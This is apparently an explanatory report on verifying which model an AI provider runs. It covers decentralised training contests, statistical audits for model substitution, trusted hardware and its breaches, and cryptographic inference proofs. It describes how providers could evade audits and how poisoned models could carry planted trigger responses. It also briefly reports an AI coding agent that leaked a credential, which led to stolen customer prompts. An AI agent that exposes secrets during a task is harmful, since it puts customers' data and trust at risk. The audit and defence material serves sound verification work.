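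Covenant-72B scored far higher on MMLU than the models trained by approved participants, though both of those models are smaller. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7, and Psyche Consilience scored 24.2, about what guessing would give on questions with four options.

The conventional models in the comparison, LLaMA-2 (2023) and K2 (2024), were old by then. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, wrote that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but might be "a bit old fashioned in 2026". The network was also small, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put its throughput at about a 300th of a leading data centre's.

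As with INTELLECT-2, the scores make serious general damage unlikely, but they wouldn't reveal a planted response to a rare phrase.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Covenant AI ran three Bittensor subnets, which are separate networks with their own tasks and rewards: Templar for pre-training, Grail for reinforcement learning and Basilica for renting out computing power. During the 72-billion-parameter run, Templar withheld half of the rewards meant for workers. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, it withheld 95% to 100% afterwards because there was no full model to train.

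The company left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, a month after it published the report. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the supposedly decentralised network and cutting off the subnets' rewards (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Steeves, also a co-author of the Gauntlet paper, denied being able to suspend rewards. He admitted selling some of the subnets' tokens, which affected their rewards, and said the subnets weren't running at the time (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026). The earlier report about withheld rewards fits that account, but it doesn't settle who controlled Bittensor.

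Dare said the team would continue decentralised training elsewhere. Some people connected with Templar moved to OpenAgents, which runs a network called Pylon and was preparing a distributed training run, according to OpenAgents' *OAPN #3*. The July 2026 version of Sarfi and colleagues' paper still lists Covenant AI as the affiliation of two of its four authors.

### A contest between whole models

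Steeves replaced Templar with a new system, Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026) quotes Steeves as saying that the old mechanism, which Steeves had originally written, was too limited because it forced everyone onto the same hardware.

Teutonic replaces the whole model instead of averaging updates. A worker downloads the current best model, improves it by any method and submits the full result as a challenger. The validator measures the loss of both models on the same text, and the challenger replaces the current best if its loss is lower by a set margin with high statistical confidence. The main contest ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026, and 203 of 2,163 challengers won, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

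Steeves had talked about training a trillion-parameter model. The contest's best model had 8.6 billion parameters, but it scored 75.3 on MMLU, compared with Covenant-72B's 67.1. Workers chose their own training data, and the model's documentation doesn't say whether anyone checked it for benchmark questions. Some of the higher score could therefore come from training on text that resembled the tests.

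Teutonic avoids some of Gauntlet's problems. Copying the current best model earns nothing because the copy has the same loss, and an oversized update can't distort the average because Teutonic doesn't average updates. But a saboteur who wins has more influence, because they set every weight in the shared model instead of contributing a seventeenth of one round's update. Later challengers start from the winner's version, so they could unknowingly pass on a planted response to a rare phrase that the validator's text doesn't contain.

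## Auditing companies that serve open models

An open network can require fingerprints, a fixed seed or a stake before it pays a worker. A customer of a commercial inference company usually has none of these safeguards. Many companies sell the same open-weight model under the same name, at different prices and speeds, and the customer sees only the text returned. Because the weights are public, the customer or another auditor can run a trusted copy of the model and compare its answers with the provider's.

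### How much the same model varies

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model designed for tasks that involve calling tools such as a search engine. After complaints about other companies' versions, Moonshot AI began to compare them with its own service. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and records which ones lead to a tool call. It then calculates

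similarity = 2 × requests on which both services called a tool ÷ (vendor's calls + official service's calls)

Karvonen and colleagues cite results from autumn 2025 in which some vendors' outputs were only 61% to 72% similar to those of Moonshot AI's official service. Because sampling is random, even the official service doesn't fully match itself between runs. Its average similarity to itself was 76% for the K2 Thinking model and 84% for another version, K2-0905, so Moonshot AI accepts scores above 73% and 80% respectively.

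In tests dated 15 November 2025, nine of 11 vendors met the standard for K2 Thinking. The exceptions were NovitaAI at 72.2% and Chutes at 68.1%. For K2-0905, ten of 12 met it, while Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%. A score of 68% is worse than it sounds because a service that called a tool on every request would score 66%, given that the official K2 Thinking service called one 1,958 times. Chutes called a tool on almost every request, making 3,657 calls.

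Moonshot AI competes with these vendors, and its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) also promotes the official service. However, the company has published its test program and half of the requests, so vendors can check their own results.

Resellers of commercial models show larger discrepancies. *Real Money, Fake Models* identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 papers, and tested eight models on each of three services. In 11 of the 24 cases, a program that identifies models from their answers to set questions matched the answers to a different model from the one advertised. Most of the models tested were closed, but DeepSeek's two open-weight models accounted for four of the 11 mismatches. One service's "DeepSeek-Chat" most resembled Gemma 2 9B, a far smaller model.

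In a controlled trial, the program missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, so false alarms would explain only about one failure in 24. But a failure doesn't always mean the customer got a cheaper model, since one service's "GPT-5-mini" looked most like the larger GPT-5.

### Fraud, faults and disclosed changes

An auditor can't tell from a poor score alone what caused it. Moonshot AI also measures the share of tool calls that have correctly formatted arguments. The official K2-0905 service scored 100%, but the model scored only 76% with the vLLM serving program and 73% with SGLang. Four commercial vendors scored between 72% and 73%. The similar scores suggest a shared software problem more than four separate frauds. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer trying to reproduce the official results also got far worse ones at first.

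Moonshot AI advises vendors to update their software, correct the format of tool-call IDs and force the model's output to fit the required structure. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the later complaints to wrong sampling settings.

A service can also run the right model badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money, but couldn't confirm it.

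Quantisation is deceptive only if the provider hides it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes a model that its developer releases in a 4-bit format, so a vendor that serves it at 4 bits is serving the genuine product. An auditor therefore has to compare a service with the configuration it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine providers and found that only two disclosed changes that would affect the output. Together AI mentioned quantisation, and Fireworks AI mentioned reusing stored answers for similar prompts.

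### Audits that need no help from the provider

An auditor can compare two collections of answers, rank each of the provider's answers among those of a trusted copy, or request greedy answers and replay them.

| Audit | What the auditor needs | Queries to the provider | Work on the trusted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Answers from the right model | 200 to 250, with 10 per prompt | The same number of answers |
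| Rank test | The model's weights | 100, with 1 per prompt | 10,000 answers |
| Greedy replay | The model's weights | 2,000 in the published case study | One prefill per answer |

### Comparing two collections of answers

Gao and colleagues' two-sample test measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. It then calculates

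distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the provider's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two collections

Suppose two answers from the same collection match at 20 positions on average. If two answers from different collections also match at 20, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 20) = 0. If they match at only 15, it is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the collections and recalculates the distance.

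The test needs only text, so it can also detect changes in a closed model by comparing the provider's current answers with its earlier ones.

With ten answers per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised and watermarked models. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written.) It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

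In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama services from the nine providers for less than $1 per audit. They flagged 11, including all four from Perplexity. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. None of Together AI's services failed, so either the ones tested weren't quantised or the test didn't detect it. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

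### Ranking one answer among many

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the trusted copy's probabilities as well as its text. The test ranks each token in an answer among all possible tokens at that position, with the copy's most likely token ranked 1. An answer's score is the average natural logarithm of its tokens' ranks. For example, an answer with three tokens ranked 1, 1 and 4 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39) ÷ 3 = 0.46.

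The auditor then generates answers to the same prompt with the trusted copy and scores them too. If seven out of ten score below the provider's 0.46, the provider's answer has a relative position of 0.7. If the provider runs the right model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the others, so over many prompts the positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread. With n prompts, it sorts the positions and calculates

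statistic = 1/(12n) + sum of (expected position − actual position)²

Here are invented results for two providers on five prompts:

| Expected position | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| **Statistic** | **0.04** | **0.64** |

With five prompts, an honest provider scores above about 0.45 only 5% of the time, so A passes and B fails. B's answers contain too many tokens to which the right model assigns low probability, as expected from a weaker model or a higher temperature. Too low a temperature would push the positions towards 0, and the test would detect that too.

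The real test uses 100 prompts and 100 local answers to each. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from a substitute model between 0% and 100%, and averaged the detection rate over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1, and one that never did better than its false alarm rate would score 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit model (three models) | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
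| 8-bit model (three models) | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Right model with a hidden jailbreak prompt (two models) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Zhu and colleagues found that neither test reliably detected 8-bit models, although Gao and colleagues had found their two-sample test effective at detecting them. The difference may come from the amount of evidence. Gao and colleagues used 250 answers of up to 50 tokens at a temperature of 1, while Zhu and colleagues used 100 answers of up to 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.5.

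The two-sample test is also more sensitive than the rank test to harmless formatting differences. When Zhu and colleagues audited Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, the two-sample test flagged it in every trial and the rank test in 19% of trials. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the two-sample test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

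### Replaying greedy answers

At a temperature of zero, sampling is greedy and involves no random draws, so the auditor can replay an answer on a trusted copy of the model without knowing the seed. The auditor then measures how far each submitted token's score falls below the highest score, which is the Token-DiFR margin without the noise.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this method on five companies that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts, allowed up to 500 tokens per answer and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. For comparison, they ran the same prompts on their own machines with 16-bit weights, 8-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache and 4-bit weights.

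Groq's average margin fell between those of the 16-bit model and the one with an 8-bit KV cache, consistent with its advertised precision. SiliconFlow advertised an 8-bit model, and its average margin was close to that model's. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the 16-bit reference.

The larger differences don't necessarily mean worse answers. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, the fixed text that a provider wraps around a customer's messages, with an older system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains much of the difference, but they didn't rerun the comparison with matching templates. An auditor who wants to measure quantisation should match the templates before accusing anyone.

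### How a provider could pass and still cheat

A provider that recognises an audit can give the auditor better service than ordinary customers get. Greedy replay is especially vulnerable because a provider could run the right model only when the temperature is zero. The two-sample test sends each prompt about ten times, which a provider could also notice. Half of Moonshot AI's test requests are public, so a provider could route those to a carefully configured machine.

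The rank test is harder for a provider to spot because it sends each prompt only once and can use ordinary questions. Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. But they didn't try the test against a provider that knew the method and could run the right model only on prompts likely to reveal a substitute.

Hidden system prompts are easy to detect if they change every answer, as the jailbreak prompts did. The vitamin-supplement prompt from the TOPLOC tests might change only answers about health. If 1% of the auditor's queries were about health, the other 99% would reveal almost nothing, so the auditor would have to suspect that the prompt concerned health and ask more questions about it.

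A provider can also send only some of its traffic to a cheaper model. Suppose it does this at random for 1% of queries. The chance that n queries all miss the cheaper model is 0.99ⁿ, so a 95% chance of meeting it at least once requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

or 299 queries. On average, three of the 299 answers would come from the cheaper model, but the auditor wouldn't know which three. A cheaper model often gives the same answer as the right one, or an equally plausible one.

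If a test of single answers catches half of the substitutes, the auditor needs 598 queries for a 95% chance of flagging at least one. If it catches a tenth, the auditor needs 2,995. False alarms add to the difficulty, because a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers would flag about three of the 299, as many as there are substitutes. Lin and Zhang suggest letting a checker abstain when it can't resolve a difference, which would reduce false accusations but could let more substitutes through.

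The rank test pools all the answers instead of judging them one at a time, but this requires far more queries. If a share q of answers comes from the cheaper model, the positions depart from an even spread by only q times as much as in a full swap. The test squares this departure, and Zhu and colleagues show that the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the result, so it grows as 1/q². If 100 queries are enough to detect a full swap, a 10% substitution takes about 10,000 and a 1% substitution about a million.

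Large-scale fraud is therefore much easier to find than occasional fraud. A provider that substitutes another model on 1% of queries saves at most 1% of its computing costs, so it has little financial incentive to do so. Occasional substitution is a greater danger when the provider wants to harm particular customers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes cryptographic proofs for such cases and for closed models, which outsiders can't replay.

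### What developers and sellers do with the results

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 in 2026, it replaced the original comparison with a broader set of six checks called the Kimi Vendor Verifier. One check confirms that the service enforces the correct sampling settings. Another uses competition maths problems with very long answers to expose quantisation and KV cache faults that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is practical for a vendor but not for most customers.

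The company also works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang to fix faults in the software that vendors share. It gives vendors early access to new models so they can test their systems before customers arrive. It promised a public leaderboard of vendors' results, but the launch announcement includes scores only for the company's own service.

Other organisations have begun to use the original comparison. EvalScope, a general testing toolkit, includes it as *k2 verifier* and uses the 2,000 public requests. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, lets customers choose which provider they use. Moonshot AI used this option to test providers individually, and customers can use it to avoid any that did badly.

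Several websites offer to test a service for model substitution, and some unofficial resellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages. A badge that the seller awards itself is weak evidence. Price isn't a useful guide either, since across the 24 cases in *Real Money, Fake Models*, services that charged more relative to the official price were no more accurate.

The researchers recommend that anyone who has to use such a service test it first, then repeat a few checks every day or every few thousand requests, because resellers can change models without notice. They also ask authors to name the service in their papers and keep the raw answers. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing, so the raw answers may be the only evidence of what a model produced.

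## Trusted hardware in open inference networks

The audits in the previous section test a provider's answers. A customer can also check the program that produces those answers if the provider runs it in a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the owner's administrator account. The processor signs an attestation, a certificate that identifies the code running inside the TEE. A customer who trusts the chip maker can use the attestation to compare that code with the published version, without repeating any of the provider's computation.

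A TEE can also keep the prompt secret from the machine's owner, as in EigenAI's reruns of disputed requests.

### How a customer checks the code

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes the usual arrangement. One request goes through these steps:

1. The provider publishes its source code, builds the program and publishes a hash of the result.
2. When the protected machine starts, the processor hashes the code that it loads. This hash is the measurement.
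3. The code inside creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The processor signs a statement that contains the measurement and the public key.
4. The customer's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the published hash.
5. If they match, the software encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only the code inside the TEE can decrypt it and pass it to the model.

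A match shows that the published code is running. Somebody still has to read that code to find out whether it saves prompts or contains a security hole.

Most of the computation happens on a GPU, which is a separate device, so the protection has to extend to it. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential computing mode that does this. The GPU signs an attestation with its own key, and the driver inside the processor's TEE checks it before setting up an encrypted connection to the GPU. The GPU also blocks outside access to its memory.

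Encrypting the traffic between CPU and GPU takes some time, but most of a language model's computation happens within the GPU. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of 4% to 8% on H100s, which shrank as batches and prompts got larger. Giving every job to two workers adds far more overhead, since it doubles the computation.

### Linking the attestation to a model and an answer

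The measurement covers the code that the processor loads at the start. The model's weights are usually loaded later. If the code accepts any file, a worker could load a smaller or quantised model without changing the measurement. The code therefore has to hash the weights and reject any file whose hash doesn't match the value in the measured program or its settings.

An attestation for a machine also doesn't show that a particular answer came from it. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, solve this by having the hardware sign

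hash of the prompt + hash of the answer + nonce

where the plus signs mean joining the values end to end. The nonce is a number used only once, so a worker can't present an old certificate as a new one. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a commercial service that returns three items: an attestation for the gateway that receives the request, a signed receipt, and a reference to the attested session with the server that ran the model. The same verification software covers six other providers, including NEAR AI and Chutes.

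Phala and NEAR AI both grew out of blockchain projects and sell access to open-weight models in TEEs. They use attestation to prove that they keep a promise of "zero data retention", meaning that they do not store prompts or answers after processing a request. The method is also spreading to closed models. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

### Attestation backed by random proofs

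Chan and colleagues at DGrid AI designed their system so that networks don't have to rely on hardware alone. The customer provisionally accepts an answer as soon as the attestation is verified, which takes less than a second. A public registry lists the measurements allowed for each model. For a small random sample of jobs, the worker must also produce a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct. Anyone else can rerun a job and challenge the result. The dispute then narrows to one layer and finally to one matrix multiplication, and a worker who loses has its stake slashed.

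The registry has the gap described above. Chan and colleagues say it ties an answer to the correct weights, but the measurement they list is of the program, and their signed statement doesn't include a hash of the weights.

Their cost estimate also looks too low. They give the average cost as

cost of running in the TEE + ρ × cost of a proof

where ρ is the share of answers that need a proof. They put the TEE's cost at 1.15 times that of ordinary inference, a figure they take from other work, and a proof at well over 1,000 times. With ρ at 1%, the total is at least 1.15 + 10, or about 11 times the cost of ordinary inference. Their procedure is cheaper than this formula because it selects 1% of batches and demands a proof for only one answer in each. With 100 answers per batch, the total falls to about 1.25, but a fake answer then has only a one in 10,000 chance of facing a spot check. The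 reported throughput, 99% of a centralised service's, comes from simulations. The 15% overhead alone would reduce it to 87%.

Challenges are difficult to combine with secret prompts, because a challenger has to rerun the model on the prompt and only the customer and the TEE can read it. The random proofs don't have this problem, because the worker makes them. But they can only expose a wrong answer, so they wouldn't reveal that somebody had broken into the hardware and copied the prompt.

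### Fake secrets in two million prompts

Secrecy and correctness can fail separately, since a provider can run the right model and still leak the prompts. In November 2026, the security company Dragos published a test of secrecy alone. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos found three breaches at providers.

According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained a web link and login credentials, such as keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. Security researchers call such decoys canary tokens. Each token appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have read that prompt or a copy.

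In the largest breach, an attacker stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before a model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it arrived. The attacker tested some of the keys within hours. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them. Some of the stolen requests carried the zero-retention setting.

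Sellers on an inference marketplace also collected prompts without a break-in, by offering the lowest prices and logging what they received. One router forwarded some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. Dragos also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, which affects the answers as well as privacy.

A Chinese AI lab that Dragos doesn't name opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention. An opened link is weaker evidence of misuse than a stolen key, because an automatic security scanner might open it. But one link turned up in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

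The test can prove that a leak happened, but it can't prove that a provider leaked nothing, because it doesn't detect a thief who copies prompts and never tries the keys.

### Who was affected

On 22 November, the marketplace OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's version of one model. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all potentially affected customers. It is adapting the canary method for regular use.

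Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has named the three companies involved, and the three that OpenRouter removed may not be the three that Dragos found breached. Miller writes that the removed providers were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala, citing a post on X. OpenRouter's public figures support this for Phala, which received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter in the month to 11 November and none after that.

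Several companies have published their own accounts:

- **Together AI** said that an AI coding agent had put a credential in a public code repository. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that an intruder used it to download stored prompt samples, which included five of the planted decoys.
- **MiniMax**, a Chinese model developer, said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them automatically. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), it found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties.
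- **Atlas Cloud**, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.
- **Phala** published incident reports on a breach of its systems.

### Whether the protected machines failed

Phala matters most here because it sells only inference in TEEs. Miller says that the attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE, and that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the theft if used properly. Phala's customers weren't getting the protection they had paid for, even though the hardware wasn't broken. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported similar problems with Phala's production traffic.

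NEAR AI had a separate breach in the same month, and this one reached inside a TEE. The server ran the model-serving program SGLang, which has a control route for loading new weights. This route can run code contained in the data it receives, so it is meant to have a password, but Miller found that NEAR AI had never set one. A bug in the company's own proxy let an outside request through. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), on 8 November the attacker could have watched the requests on one server, including confidential ones. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 agents that weren't running in a TEE.

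In this case the hardware worked as its makers promise. It protects a program from the machine's owner, but not from flaws in the program itself. Because the code was measured when it was loaded, an attestation made during the attack would probably still have matched the published code. An attacker who can run code inside the protected environment could presumably also change the answers, though NEAR AI doesn't report that this happened.

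Management software can also undermine a TEE. In June 2026, Phala described a flaw that let an attacker replace the start-up script on other customers' protected machines with one that copied their secrets. Replacing the script restarted each machine, which then ran the new version. According to Phala, the flaw affected only machines whose keys were managed off the blockchain, and left the attestation system intact.

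### When the worker owns the machine

All of these attacks came over a network. In a permissionless network, the worker owns the protected machine and can open the case.

The weak point is the connection between the processor and its memory chips. The processor encrypts everything it sends to them, but to keep large memories fast, recent server processors encrypt the same value at the same address the same way every time. Someone who records the traffic can't read it directly, but can see when a value repeats at an address and use the patterns to work out secrets.

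Academic researchers published three attacks of this kind in autumn 2025. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM used about $50 of parts to defeat Intel and AMD protections on machines with older DDR4 memory. WireTap recovered an Intel processor's attestation key, also on DDR4. TEE.fail, by researchers mostly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, did the same on current servers with DDR5 memory, with equipment costing less than $1,000. It also extracted secret keys from a machine protected by AMD's technology.

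An attestation key is worth much more to an attacker than one customer's prompt. With the key, the attacker can run a small model on an ordinary machine, sign its answers as the output of approved code and read every prompt. The customer's software would still accept the certificate. The attack also undermines the GPU's protection, because the customer relies on the processor's TEE to check the GPU and encrypt the connection to it.

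Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia said physical security measures reduce the risk to its GPUs. These replies are reasonable for a cloud company with guards and locked server rooms, but they offer little to a network whose workers keep the machines at home and earn money from each job.

The network can still use other checks to detect a smaller model. For example, a validator can send its own test prompts and replay the answers without seeing any customer's text, but no such check can detect whether prompts have been copied.

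### Known data centres, public logs and audits

A network can make physical tampering harder by accepting attestations only from processors in known data centres. Each processor has its own certificate, so the network can keep a list of approved processors. An attacker would then need access to the building, or to the machine before it was installed. However, customers have to trust the data centre and whoever keeps the list, and the network is no longer fully permissionless. The restriction would also exclude people with gaming cards such as the RTX 3090s that INTELLECT-2 accepted, but those cards don't have a confidential computing mode anyway.

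Public logs of attestations and code changes help with faults in the software. They let an auditor find out what code was running on a particular day, even if the provider has since replaced it. They also make it harder for a provider to show auditors one version of the code and run another for customers.

The NEAR AI breach is a test of how well outside review of released software works. teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, had reviewed every software image that NEAR AI had released since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control routes had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them from outside requests. It missed the route that could run code and the bug in the proxy, which together turned this weakness into a break-in.

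Volunteers do most of this work. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of dstack, which both Phala and NEAR AI use. None of the providers Miller knows of pays outsiders for reporting flaws in it.

Volunteers also missed a weakness in Venice, a reseller that advertises end-to-end encryption and uses the same software. The customer's software sends a key to encrypt the answer, but sends it outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites it every time. An insider could substitute another key and read the answers, even if the right model had produced them in a working TEE. Nobody noticed the problem in four reviews of this code since March, including one by Miller.

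## Cryptographic proofs of inference and their cost

A customer who relies on attestation has to trust the chip maker and anyone who can open the machine's case. Replay avoids this, but it needs a GPU and a copy of the weights, so most customers have to trust a validator that has both. Outsiders can't replay a closed model because they don't have its weights.

A cryptographic proof removes the need for a trusted validator, but making the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. The worker sends the proof with the answer, and anyone can check it at any later time on an ordinary processor, without the weights.

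### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose a worker multiplies A by B and reports the result as C. The validator picks a random vector r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

The two sides agree if C is correct, because the brackets in a matrix product can go in either place. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct C then has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (2, 3), the validator gets:

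| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Br | (28, 38) |
| A(Br) | (104, 236) |
| Cr for the correct C | (104, 236) |
| Cr if the worker reports 51 instead of 50 | (104, 239) |

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the ordinary method of multiplying A by B takes about 69 billion multiplications, and this check takes about 50 million.

A wrong C passes only if its errors cancel when C is multiplied by r. A worker that knew r would be (2, 3) could add 3 to the first number in a row and subtract 2 from the second, since 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0. The worker must therefore commit to C before it learns r. If the validator then draws each entry of r at random from two billion possible values, a wrong C has at most a one in two billion chance of passing.

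The check also requires exact arithmetic, so proof systems usually replace the floating-point model with a version that uses whole numbers.

### From one product to a whole model

The validator in this example still needs all three matrices. Sumcheck, a method for checking long sums, reduces a claim about a whole matrix to a claim about a single value. Suppose a worker claims that the four numbers in this grid add up to 10:

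| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x = 0** | 3 | 1 |
| **x = 1** | 4 | 2 |

The formula f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y gives all four numbers, and it also gives values for points outside the grid. The check goes as follows:

1. The worker sends a formula for the sum of row x, which is 4 + 2x. The validator confirms that rows 0 and 1 add up to 4 + 6 = 10.
2. The validator picks a random x, say 5. The worker now has to show that "row 5" adds up to 14.
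3. The worker sends a formula for the values in that row, 8 − 2y. The validator confirms that 8 + 6 = 14.
4. The validator picks a random y, say 3. The formula gives 2, so the only claim left to check is f(5, 3) = 2.

A worker that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula at the start, such as 4 + 3x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value at a random x. At x = 5, it gives 19 instead of 14. The worker then has to defend that wrong value in the next round, and its claims almost certainly stay false through the last round. A sum of a billion numbers needs only about 30 rounds.

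Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so sumcheck also works for a layer of a model. It ends with a claim about two values, one derived from the layer's weights and the other from its inputs. The previous layer produced those inputs, so another sumcheck checks them, and this repeats back to the prompt, which the customer knows.

The worker commits to its weights before answering any requests, so that claims about them can be checked. It encodes the weights with an error-correcting code and publishes the root of a Merkle tree built over the result. Changing even one weight changes a large share of the encoded positions, so the worker can show that a claimed value is consistent with the committed weights by revealing a small random selection of positions.

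Some steps, such as the softmax function in attention, aren't simple sums and products. For these, the worker shows that every pair of input and output appears in a public table. To avoid a live exchange of messages, the worker derives the "random" choices from a hash of everything it has committed to so far. The worker can't predict these choices before committing, and anyone can recompute them. A zero-knowledge proof also adds random masks so that nobody can learn anything about the weights from the revealed values.

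### zkLLM in 2024

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) described in *zkLLM* what they believed was the first zero-knowledge proof system designed for large language models. A single table covering every possible softmax input would be too large to build, so they split each input into five parts. Because e^(a + b) = e^a × e^b, five tables of 65,536 entries were then enough.

On an A100, committing to Llama 2 13B took 986 seconds, and proving one pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds. The proof was 188 kB and took 3.95 seconds to check. Some later papers give the 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, but Sun, Li and Zhang list it as the time to make one.

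Converting the model to whole numbers raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, only from 6.520 to 6.528. But each request took 13 minutes of GPU time, which is far too slow for a service that answers in seconds.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, among others. The team tested it on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and the proving work depends mainly on the number used.

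The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that making the commitment takes about 39 minutes and that it covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one. The prover needs an H100 with 80 GB of memory and about 290 GB of ordinary memory, because it streams the weights to the GPU one part at a time.

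The provider makes the proofs after it has sent the answers. Proving a batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each takes about 221 seconds, or 111 tokens per second. Proving a single request takes about a minute, at 17 tokens per second. Each proof is 18.78 MB, about 2,200 times the size of TOPLOC fingerprints for the same text. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

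### What a FlashProve proof leaves out

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, describes FlashProve's limits in detail. By default, a proof checks only one token, the greedy choice that follows a window of up to 1,024 tokens. The proof therefore shows what the committed model would write next, but not that the model wrote the preceding text. A small model could have written that text, as in the trick that defeats fingerprints. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser rule than greedy choice.

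FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, so it can't show that a worker used the assigned seed. If a provider cuts an answer short, the proof is still valid for the shorter answer.

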